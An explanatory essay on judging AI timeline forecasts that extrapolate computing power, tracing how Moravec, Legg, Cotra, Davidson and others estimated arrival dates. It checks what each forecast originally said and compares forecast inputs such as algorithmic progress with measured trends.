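# Judging forecasts about AI that extrapolate computing power, and deciding when an absurd-sounding forecast deserves belief

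## What a compute-extrapolation forecast is

A compute-extrapolation forecast is a prediction of the year in which artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some high level of ability, usually the human level. The forecaster estimates how much computing power such an AI would need, then extends the growth of computing power into the future to find the year it reaches that amount. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, found that about half of the analyses then on record used this method. In the typical version she described, the forecaster estimates how much computation the human brain does, extends the falling price of hardware until that much computation becomes cheap, and adds a guess at how long the software will take after that.

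### The vocabulary

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to the essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Older forecasts are based on how many operations per second a machine needs to keep up with a brain, while newer ones are based on the total number of operations needed to train the system.

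An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude. The base-10 logarithm, log10, converts a multiple into orders of magnitude.

Growth comes from better methods as well as more hardware. *Algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance as methods improve. If a laboratory's programmers learn to get last year's result with a tenth of the compute, and the laboratory also buys ten times as much hardware, it can do what would have taken a hundred times the compute under the old methods. Forecasters say its *effective compute*, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress since a base year, has grown a hundredfold.

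The *compute requirement* is the amount of compute a forecaster assumes the predicted ability will take. A *biological anchor* is a compute requirement derived from a living system, such as the human brain. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though forecasters draw the line in different places. *Transformative AI* means AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.

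### The arrival formula

Nearly every forecast in this family is a version of one calculation:

> arrival year = start year + log10(requirement ÷ compute available now) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

In an invented example, the largest training run in 2020 uses 10^24 FLOP, the forecaster thinks AGI needs 10^30, and compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. Closing the gap of six orders of magnitude takes twelve years, so the forecaster predicts AGI in 2032. If algorithmic progress adds another quarter of an order of magnitude a year to effective compute, the gap closes in eight years and the predicted date becomes 2028.

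When growth is fast, a very large error in the compute requirement can shift the forecast date less than a modest error in the growth rate. If the requirement is a thousand times higher than assumed, the gap widens from six orders of magnitude to nine and the date slips four years, from 2028 to 2032. If growth runs at half the assumed rate, the wait doubles and the date slips eight years, to 2036. When growth is slow, a large error in the requirement also causes a long delay. Nick Bostrom's 1997 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* uses a version of Moore's law in which processor speed doubles every eighteen months, or about a fifth of an order of magnitude a year. At that pace, a thousandfold increase in the requirement adds fifteen years. Grace gives the same figure for the difference between waiting until human-level hardware costs a thousand dollars and building it as soon as it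 costs a million. She thinks a developer would happily pay the million, so forecasts that assume the thousand-dollar price give too late a date for the first machine.

Grace's more fundamental objection is that the formula also treats the requirement as a single fixed number. Software quality and hardware can substitute for each other. In the board game Go, a strong program called MoGo running 64 simulations played about as well as a weak one, FatMan, running 1,024. Computers reached human level at chess with far less hardware than it would take to match a brain, because people can write a more efficient chess program than evolution did. The first human-level AI could likewise need much more compute than the brain or much less. The date when hardware matches the brain is a good forecast only if large differences in software quality barely change the requirement, and Grace knew of no strong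 evidence either way.

Some forecasters account for software by adding a delay to the date when they expect sufficient hardware. In 1988 the AI scientist David Waltz expected human-level hardware in 2017 and allowed perhaps twenty more years for the AI itself, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, judged that every such delay he had seen was based on the forecaster's intuition, and he gave the whole method very little weight.

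### From Good to the benchmark models

This line of forecasts begins, more or less, with the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. He expected an "ultra-intelligent machine" within a few decades, which he had defined in 1965 as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He also proposed an association to deal with the dangers. AI Impacts gives his date as 1993, give or take a decade, while Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes the paper as "c. 1994 ± 10". No such machine had appeared by 2004, the end of the later range.

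Good's reasoning was only partly an extrapolation of compute. According to AI Impacts' summary, he relied on the number of neurons in the brain and the arrival of cheap, fast, well-organized components, and saw a good understanding of language as another route to machine intelligence. He had also made earlier forecasts. Muehlhauser traced one to 1959, when Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 Good gave the date as 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. Over the next eight years he pushed his central date back by about sixteen years, to about 1994.

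The table traces the series from there. The dates for Kurzweil and Legg come from AI Impacts. The dates for Moravec, Cotra and the forecasts after Cotra's come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduces the most recent model in the series.

| Made | Forecaster or model | Event | Date predicted | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | I. J. Good | Ultraintelligent machine | 1993 or 1994, ± 10 years | Number of neurons in the brain |
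| 1988, revised 1999 | Hans Moravec | Human-level AI | 2010, then 2040 | Operations per second of the brain |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Operations per second of the brain |
| 2009 | Shane Legg | Human-level AI | 2028 | Operations per second of the brain (AI Futures); progress in neuroscience and AI (AI Impacts) |
| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 (median) | Compute to train a system like the brain |
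| 2023 | Tom Davidson | AGI | 2040 | As Cotra |
| By 2025 | GATE, from the research group Epoch AI | AGI | 2034 | As Cotra |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 model | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 | Trend in the length of coding tasks |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model | Superhuman coder | 2032 | Trend in the length of coding tasks |

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg replaced Good's rough appeal to neurons with an estimate of the brain's processing speed. Cotra instead estimated the compute needed to *train* such a system, and used effective compute to account for algorithmic progress. Davidson and Epoch AI set the training requirement the same way but added a feedback loop, in which AI does a growing share of AI research and so speeds up its own improvement.

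The latest forecasting models no longer use the brain to estimate how much compute is needed. The AI Futures Model instead uses measurements of AI systems' *time horizons* by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to the level they think full automation of coding requires, then estimate the effective compute needed to reach it. The comparison between test tasks and real work is doubtful, as the comparison with biology was, but new systems keep providing data on it.

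### Why these forecasts sounded absurd

Part of the trouble was the size of the numbers. The mathematician Claude Shannon said in 1963 that people's predictions are far too conservative because they extrapolate in a straight line while technology grows exponentially. Muehlhauser unintentionally gives an example. In 1961 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was arguing about what an IBM 704, a serious computer at the time, might do with more memory. A smartphone of the 2010s was 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704, and an accurate forecast of that phone would have sounded barely sane in 1961.

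But Shannon also gave the best reason for doubting that speed would be enough to produce a thinking machine. The simulated nerve nets of his day had a few thousand cells, while the brain was thought to have about ten billion (the modern count is 86 billion). He wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them. He thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

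A sizeable minority of AI researchers shared something like Good's schedule, though for a lesser machine. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level systems within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later still. By the early to mid 1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was, and in 1976 one of them, Drew McDermott, placed the field "on the border of crackpottery". A later search for individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992 found only three, two by Moravec and one by Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power. The field had grown wary of naming dates, and anyone who did so in print during this period was probably using this method.

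### Why they are hard to judge

Most of these forecasts can't yet be checked against what happened. By late 2026, only two of the central dates in the table had passed, Good's and Moravec's first, and both forecasts were wrong. Whether AGI has arrived since, or soon will, is in dispute. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check calibration, which is whether the things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking it takes many results, and someone who forecasts thirty years ahead may get only one in a career, while a weather forecaster gets one every day.

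Whether a forecast comes true also depends on the definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) require performance matching the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and consider it plausible that developers will build such systems by 2030. Muehlhauser suggested a test in which the machine must equal the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He complained that hardly any forecaster had been so exact.

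The choice of milestone can matter more than anything in the formula. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labor it was 2116. Some forecasts are only about hardware. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicts that cheap, sufficiently powerful hardware will arrive in the 2020s, which a reader could easily mistake for a prediction of AGI.

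Because so little is settled, competent people disagree about the method's record. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, subtitled his 2021 critique *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* "The Trick That Never Works" and opened it with Moravec's failed forecast for 2010. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits the same method with a surprisingly good record, because Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg seem to have done better than their contemporaries probably would have. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges Cotra's premises impressive but her conclusion twenty years too late. That last judgment assumes an arrival around 2030, which is itself in dispute.

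Someone who wants to judge such a forecast has to answer these questions, and the order matters because each answer feeds the next:

1. What exactly did the forecaster predict, by when and how confidently? Only the words written at the time count, since people unconsciously edit their memories until they were right all along, as *AI prediction case study 1* warns.
2. Which part of the calculation held and which failed: the growth of compute, the requirement, or the step from compute to ability?
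3. How far could the trend be expected to run, and what might have stopped it?
4. Did the forecast beat a *baseline forecast*, meaning what a simple rule or other people predicted at the same time?
5. How many similar forecasts did their makers never publish, or everyone else forget?
6. If the claim sounds absurd, how probable was it before the evidence came in, and how far should that evidence shift the estimate?
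7. What probability is left for the predicted event once the judge allows for the chance that the model itself is wrong?

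## Establishing what a past forecast actually said

Scoring an old forecast starts with finding what the forecaster wrote at the time and copying out five things:

- the milestone, with whatever definition the forecaster gave;
- the date or range of dates;
- the meaning of the date, which may be the median (the year by which the event is 50% likely), the mode (the single most likely year), the mean, or only the first year in which enough hardware exists;
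- the conditions, such as a level of funding or a price;
- every later revision, with its own date.

The forecasts of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, show why it is worth checking what a forecast actually said. Critics cite his book *Mind Children* (1988) for a failed prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, while admirers cite it for predicting, about forty years ahead, roughly when hardware as powerful as the brain would become cheap.

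### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec took his compute requirement from the eye. The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball, picks out edges and movement in an image before passing the result to the rest of the brain. Neuroscientists understand its circuits unusually well, and Moravec had spent years writing robot vision programs that do the same job, so he could count how many computer instructions the job takes. In his 1998 essay, Moravec reasoned as follows:

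1. About a million fibers leave the retina, and each one reports on its own small patch of the image.
2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections of an edge or a movement every second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. Moravec writes this as 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
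4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

In *Mind Children* he had started from the same billion for the retina but ended at 10^13 for the brain, a tenth of his later figure. Moravec (2004) explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a short history of his own predictions, that in the book he had scaled up by the number of neurons. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Scaling by neurons multiplies the retina's figure by ten thousand, and scaling by volume multiplies it by a hundred thousand. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing, per neuron or per cubic centimeter, as the retina does.

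Moravec checked his estimate of the human brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer while playing, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would make the two evenly matched, as they nearly were. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

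Moravec's estimate also assumes very efficient programs, a condition people tend to leave out. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 10^14 instructions per second is a thousand per neuron, which Moravec said was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed that programs would instead reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. His figure is therefore the compute needed to run such a program, which somebody would still have to write.

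### Supercomputers, cheap computers and thinking machines

Moravec gave separate dates for three events: a supercomputer with the computing power of a brain, a cheap computer with the same power, and a machine that thinks as well as a person.

The argument over *Mind Children* is mostly about one sentence on hardware. Moravec wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach the necessary ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would do so by 2030. He predicted the robots themselves by 2038, fifty years after the book came out, in a first line that Kirkus Reviews quoted: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." M. Mitchell Waldrop, who reviewed the book for the *New York Times* in January 1989, also understood him to mean about fifty years.

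The 1998 essay explains why the supercomputer date is not a date for AI. Moravec expected the biggest machines to be more than powerful enough within a decade, so by about 2008, but he did not expect anyone to use them this way. Why tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial person, he asked, when there were already millions of inexpensive real ones? AI research would have to wait until a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. (Grace, as described above, thinks a developer would pay far more than that for the first such machine.)

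Moravec had seen AI researchers miss out on growth in computing power before. By his account, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec's argument implied that AI would have advanced much faster if the field had put a few researchers on supercomputers and dismissed everyone else. Moravec replied that AI had never had the money, because all the millions spent on it over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer. The few that existed were mostly used to design nuclear weapons or break codes.

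Moravec's 1998 essay gives only a loose date for human-level ability. He compared advancing computers to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess, and expected it to cover the highest peaks of human skill "within another half century", or by about 2048. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he gave a more definite date, predicting a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being "by 2040". He also predicted that by 2010 there would be person-sized robots with roughly the mind of a lizard, able to do simple chores such as dusting and taking out the garbage.

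He also described what would prove him wrong. If more computing power does not lead to human-level ability, he said, people will eventually find particular skills that robots still lack after their computers match the power of the whole brain. Few forecasters state such a test in advance, and a judge should copy it along with the date.

Moravec's earliest forecast was much bolder. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978) compared human vision with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. Moravec estimated that the visual system applies 10,000 simple operations a second to a million-pixel picture. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it at least 1.6 million times slower. He concluded that engineers could close a roughly millionfold gap in ten years.

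| Text | Brain's power in a large machine | Brain's power in a cheap machine | Human-level machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay, revised 1978 | Possible within ten years | No date | "Perhaps by the next decade" |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | Before 2010, for $10 million | By 2030, for $1,000 | Common by 2038 |
| 1998 essay | About 2008 | 2020s, for $1,000 | By about 2048 |
| *Rise of the Robots*, 1999 | No date | 2029 to 2039 | By 2040 |

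Moravec's dates for cheap hardware hardly changed between 1988 and 1998, even though he had raised the computing requirement tenfold. At the pace of Moore's law, that increase should have added about five years. He explained in 2004 that the dates hardly changed because newer data showed the cost of computing falling faster than before.

### One book, two reputations

Moravec's hardware forecast for 2010 came true early. In a footnote to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says that Moravec "just about nailed this part" and dates the first supercomputer capable of ten trillion operations per second to 2008. That date is at least four years too late, because Moravec wrote in April 2004 that several supercomputers had passed that speed by the early 2000s. Virginia Tech had just built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, below the $10 million he had allowed.

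Moravec's forecast for cheap hardware also looks good, but how good depends on which of his requirements the judge uses. According to *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025), an RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022, performs about 80 trillion operations a second and cost $2,000 to $4,000 at the time of the review. That is 20 to 40 trillion per $1,000, two to four times what his 1988 book required by 2030, and five years early. His 1998 essay required 100 trillion, which is 2.5 to 5 times what the card provides, before any allowance for inflation. His forecast for memory is harder to score. He wanted 100 terabits, about 12.5 terabytes, for the same $1,000. The reviewer notes that disks were already big enough, but that if Moravec meant working memory, the forecast might not be met until 2030.

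None of this shows that Moravec was right about AI, and the reviewer leaves that question open. The claim that he was wrong comes from the other way of citing the book. Yudkowsky's critique opens with a conversation, marked as imaginary and set in 1988, in which Moravec presents *Mind Children* and says he projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". The date still reads as a report of what the book contains. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which is much more favorable to Moravec, also lists his 1988 forecast as human-level AI in 2010.

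Several readers objected to Yudkowsky's account of Moravec in the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano quoted the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer and the $1,000 computer, and called Yudkowsky's version uncharitable and probably a misreading. He thought Moravec expected transformative effects sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI 2027 forecast, skimmed the book and found predictions of a personal computer as powerful as a brain in forty years and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed to the 1998 essay, in which cheap hardware is only a precondition for the research that follows.

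Yudkowsky replied to Gwern that the two texts were written ten years apart, and that Moravec may have changed his argument after his first prediction began to look less likely. He is right that an essay from 1998 can't prove what Moravec meant in 1988, but the passages from the 1988 book settle the matter. They give 2010 as the date for the supercomputer and 2038 as the date for the robots. So the retelling is unfair to Moravec on the date, and his 1988 forecast of human-level AI has not yet failed. Yudkowsky's broader objection, that nobody can use a hardware trend to predict when AI will arrive, applies equally to 2038.

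Moravec's 1976 forecast is a better example of a failed one, since no machine of human ability appeared in the 1980s. But he wrote only that engineers *could* close the gap in ten years. In 2004 he recalled working out in 1974 that this would take an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon program, with perhaps a million of Intel's new single-chip computers connected together at a cost of a few billion dollars. Nobody funded such an effort, so a strict judge would call the forecast untested. A harsher judge would add that he misjudged how much anyone would spend on AI, which was part of what he needed to get right.

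### Shane Legg's late 2020s

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has a reputation for having picked 2028 long ago and never changed the date. Accounts differ on when he first picked it. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, a profile in an archive of statements by people in AI, dates the forecast to 2009, as does AI Impacts. A news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI* dates it to a post on his blog at the very end of 2011. Both dates could be right if he repeated in 2011 what he had written in 2009. These are all retellings, and only the posts themselves can settle when he first made the forecast and whether its wording changed.

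Legg gave a probability distribution rather than a single year. AIgazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* describes a chart in which the most likely year is about 2025 and the mean is about 2028. The mean is later than the mode because the curve has a long tail of late dates. The median of such a curve usually falls between the two, here at about 2026 or 2027. The usual summary, "a 50% chance by 2028", therefore slightly misstates the forecast by treating the mean as the median. The error here is only a year or two, but it could be decades for a forecast with a longer tail.

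AGIRecord, a site that keeps score of AGI predictions, makes a much worse mistake in its entry on Shane Legg. It lists his predicted arrival date as 2018 and marks the forecast as closed and incorrect. But in the words it attributes to him, Legg gives about 2025 as the most likely year and mentions 2018 only as an early date with significant probability. That forecast isn't wrong just because AGI didn't arrive by 2018.

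Legg has recently given nearly the same date. In a December 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he put AGI one to five years away and probably about two, according to Frontier Voices. The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that he meant *minimal AGI*, an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects *full AGI* three to six years later, covering the whole range of human thought, including exceptional feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He repeated the 50% figure in a public exchange online while hiring a senior economist to study the economy after AGI, as AIgazine reports in *DeepMind scientist puts 50% odds on minimal AGI by 2028*.

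Whether his forecast has changed depends on what he originally meant. The Lifeboat Foundation's repost describes the original milestone as AI about as smart as humans, which could mean minimal or full AGI. If he meant minimal AGI, his forecast has stayed the same for sixteen years. If he meant full AGI, it has moved later, to between 2031 and 2034, which is three to six years after 2028. Frontier Voices credits him with forecasting "minimal AGI" in 2009, but a judge should check that he used the term then before praising his consistency.

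### Common errors in the retelling

Readers often mistake a paraphrase for the forecaster's own words. According to the publisher's description of *Mind Children* on LibraryThing, Moravec expected machines to reach human equivalence "within forty years", but his opening sentence gives fifty. Forty years was his figure for the $1,000 computer. The line under the title of *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date by which robots will start to rival human intelligence, but the text below it gives 2040.

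Even a forecaster's own recollection may not match the published forecast. In 2004 Moravec remembered his book as predicting a $10,000 computer with the brain's power by about 2020 or 2030, but the book predicts a $1,000 one by 2030. A tenfold difference in price again shifts the date by about five years, so anyone who scored him from memory, even Moravec himself, would be scoring a different forecast.

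A hardware date is easier to mistake for an AI date when the forecaster puts the two close together. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec allowed 30 or 40 years for a typical personal computer to gain the millionfold increase it needed, which means the hardware would be ready between 2029 and 2039. He expected a thinking machine by 2040. If the hardware arrived in 2039, programmers would have one year to finish the software. A judge can usually tell the dates apart by checking whether the sentence is about a computer's speed and price or about what the machine can do. But when the dates are this close, the forecaster has in effect assumed that the software will be ready when the hardware is, and the judge should record that assumption too.

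Ignoring a revision can make a forecaster look better or worse. Someone who quotes only Moravec's 1976 essay will find him wildly wrong, although his later *Rise of the Robots* contains a forecast that still has years to run. In 1976 he thought human equivalence might be about ten years away. In 1988 he expected human-equivalent robots to be common within fifty years, in 1995 he wrote in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* that robots would surpass people in about fifty, and in 1998 the wait was still about half a century. Because the wait stayed about the same from 1988 to 1998, the expected date moved about ten years later. In 1999 he shortened the wait to about forty years by giving a date of 2040.

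## Finding which part of a forecast failed

A forecast that multiplies several estimates can miss because just one of them was wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on transformative AI is a good example to examine because she stated each input separately. Her median date is near 2050, so nobody can say yet that the forecast failed. But readers can already compare most of her inputs with measurements, and several of them concern years that have passed.

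Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary, the foundation had about $20 billion and wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra's report was still a draft when Filan (2021) interviewed her about it in May 2021 for *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

### How the report arrives at 2050

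Nobody knew the compute requirement, so Cotra made six estimates from biology and weighted each by the probability that it was right.

| Anchor | What it assumes AI training must match | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does while a child grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
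| Long horizon | The same network, with tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since they first evolved | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the above | 10% |

Most of the weight is on the three brain-sized networks. They differ only in their *horizon*, which is how long the network has to work before anyone can tell whether it did well. A network that predicts the next word of a text finds out almost at once, but one that is learning to run a research project might wait months. Roughly:

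> training compute = compute per second of running × seconds per trial × number of trials

A one-hour horizon therefore needs 3,600 times as much compute as a one-second horizon, or about three and a half orders of magnitude more. The evolution anchor is much higher still. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, are so numerous that Cotra could treat all other animals as negligible.

She then estimated how fast developers would close the gap:

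- **Price.** A dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years.
- **Spending.** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the leading economy.
- **Algorithmic progress.** The compute requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

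As yearly multiples, these are about 1.3 for price, 1.4 for spending and 1.3 for algorithmic progress. Together, they make effective compute grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his February 2026 review of the report, Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. At that rate, the arrival formula gives a wait of 31 years and a date of 2051.

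The match with Cotra's median is partly luck, because growth in her model isn't constant. A $1 billion run at her 2025 price would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach that from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, compute must grow about fivefold a year, and growth in her model slows after that. She also gave a 10% probability to the requirement being above all her anchors, which makes the median later. The constant-growth version is still useful for seeing how much each input matters.

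### What Davidson changed

Tom Davidson's 2023 model starts from a similar requirement, 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, but it tracks the share of tasks that AI can do, weighted by what people earned from those tasks in 2020, rather than treating AGI as a single event. In Davidson's central estimate, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and reaching 100% takes another four.

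In the model, AI speeds up its own improvement as it becomes able to do a larger share of AI research. This feedback loop has a small effect at first and an enormous one close to full automation. Once AI can do about a fifth of AI research, investors "wake up" and spending climbs much faster. Each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

Alexander says the feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox, who re-ran the model in 2025, says its original date for automation of the whole economy was about 2040. Either way, the loop brought AGI forward by roughly a decade. But Alexander judges that self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect in early 2026, so the loop can't be the reason Cotra's date now looks late.

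### Comparing the inputs with the record

Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with measurements from Epoch AI, and Alexander used the same comparison to judge Cotra. With some details from Crox's work, it looks like this:

| Input | Cotra | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.4x a year | About $400 million for GPT-4.5; recent growth about 2.5x a year | Right order of magnitude; later growth not settled |
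| Compute per dollar | 1.3x a year | 1.35x to 1.6x a year | Slightly too low |
| Length of training runs | No growth | Some growth | Left out |
| Algorithmic progress | About 1.3x a year | About 3x a year | Much too low |

Cotra's spending forecast is more impressive than it looks now, because in 2020 no one had spent close to $1 billion on a training run. One reader of Alexander's review argued that nobody could have foreseen the investment boom that followed ChatGPT, so it was unfair to hold the date against her. Alexander replied that she had foreseen it. As he recalled, she had predicted the size of the largest model of 2025 almost exactly, apparently because she thought companies were being silly not to spend more and would soon do so.

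Alexander and Crox give different totals. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and that it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. Crox gives a factor of 2.5 for Davidson's original model and about 12 for the measured trend.

The 3.6 is almost certainly a slip. Earlier in the same review, 3.6 is the measured growth of physical compute, which Alexander multiplies by 3.0 for algorithmic progress to get 10.7 (the inputs are rounded). For Cotra's expected total to be 3.6 as well, with spending growing 1.4 times a year and algorithms improving 1.3 times, the price of compute would have to halve every year, but she expected it to halve every two and a half years. Davidson's settings also imply a lower total of roughly 2.5, from physical compute growing about 1.9 times a year, software improving about 1.25 times, and slow gains in hardware.

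The gap between 10.7 and 12 comes from a difference in method. Alexander got his figure for physical compute by multiplying separate estimates for spending, price and the length of training runs. Crox started from Epoch AI's direct count of the compute in large training runs, which was growing four to five times a year. He noted that Epoch AI's component estimates didn't multiply to its total. Spending growth of 2.6 times and a price improvement of 1.35 times make only 3.5, while its headline figure was 4.6.

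The choice between these totals has a large effect on the date, as the arrival formula shows for a gap of twelve orders of magnitude starting in 2020:

| Growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date | Delay if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 30.2 | 2050 | 2.5 years |
| 3.6x a year | 21.6 | About 2042 | 1.8 years |
| 10.7x a year | 11.7 | About 2032 | 1.0 year |
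| 12x a year | 11.1 | 2031 | 0.9 years |

Using 3.6 as Cotra's assumption gives a forecast of AGI in about 2042, which doesn't match her median. The last column shows why the strange anchors added so little error to her forecast. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by one to two and a half years, whereas the error in the growth rate moves it by eighteen.

Alexander blames almost all of that error on algorithmic progress and says that correcting this input would have brought the forecast very close. The arithmetic partly supports him. Raising algorithmic progress alone from 1.3 to 3 moves the date from 2051 to 2036, but raising only the growth of physical compute, from about 1.9 to 3.6, moves it to 2038. Whichever correction is made first looks decisive, and the other then moves the date by only a few more years, because the wait depends on the reciprocal of the growth rate.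 A judge who changes one input at a time should therefore try the changes in more than one order before deciding which error was to blame.

Algorithmic progress is still the clearest failure. Cotra's figures for physical compute were good up to 2025, and her model has slow growth only after that. Whether that growth is too slow depends on how long developers can keep increasing their spending at the recent rate.

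### Were the anchors any good?

The lifetime anchor has failed in its simplest form. If the brain does about 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of experience comes to about 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI used about thirty times that much computation to train GPT-4, which was not AGI. Cotra gave this anchor the lowest weight of the six.

Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor can also be ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person a few seconds. When he wrote, the systems METR tested were progressing through tasks of several hours. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. But METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a finished system can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the trials a system learns from. A system that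 learned mostly by predicting one word at a time can now complete a task that takes hours, which if anything counts in favor of short-horizon training. Also, nobody has yet trained a network as large as the short-horizon anchor assumes.

Alexander also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, since people who leave a company within a year still do useful work there. Some of his readers replied that those people rely on colleagues who stay and on records others kept. Alexander concludes that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would hardly change the answer.

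One critic found that defense alarming. He argued that averaging helps when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but if one of a method's estimates depends on how many nematodes have ever lived, there is reason to distrust the others too. That's a fair criticism of the report's reasoning, but it doesn't explain why the forecast date was wrong, because the error in the growth rate mattered more than any plausible error in the anchors.

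To estimate the requirement, Cotra had to judge how much less efficient the algorithms of 2020 were than the brain. She did this partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural equivalents, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Another reader pointed out that these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide almost no evidence about the state of algorithms in 2020. Alexander replied that Cotra had also compared AI systems with animals that have similar numbers of neurons, which might avoid some of the problem.

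### Where the low figure came from

Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress, and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

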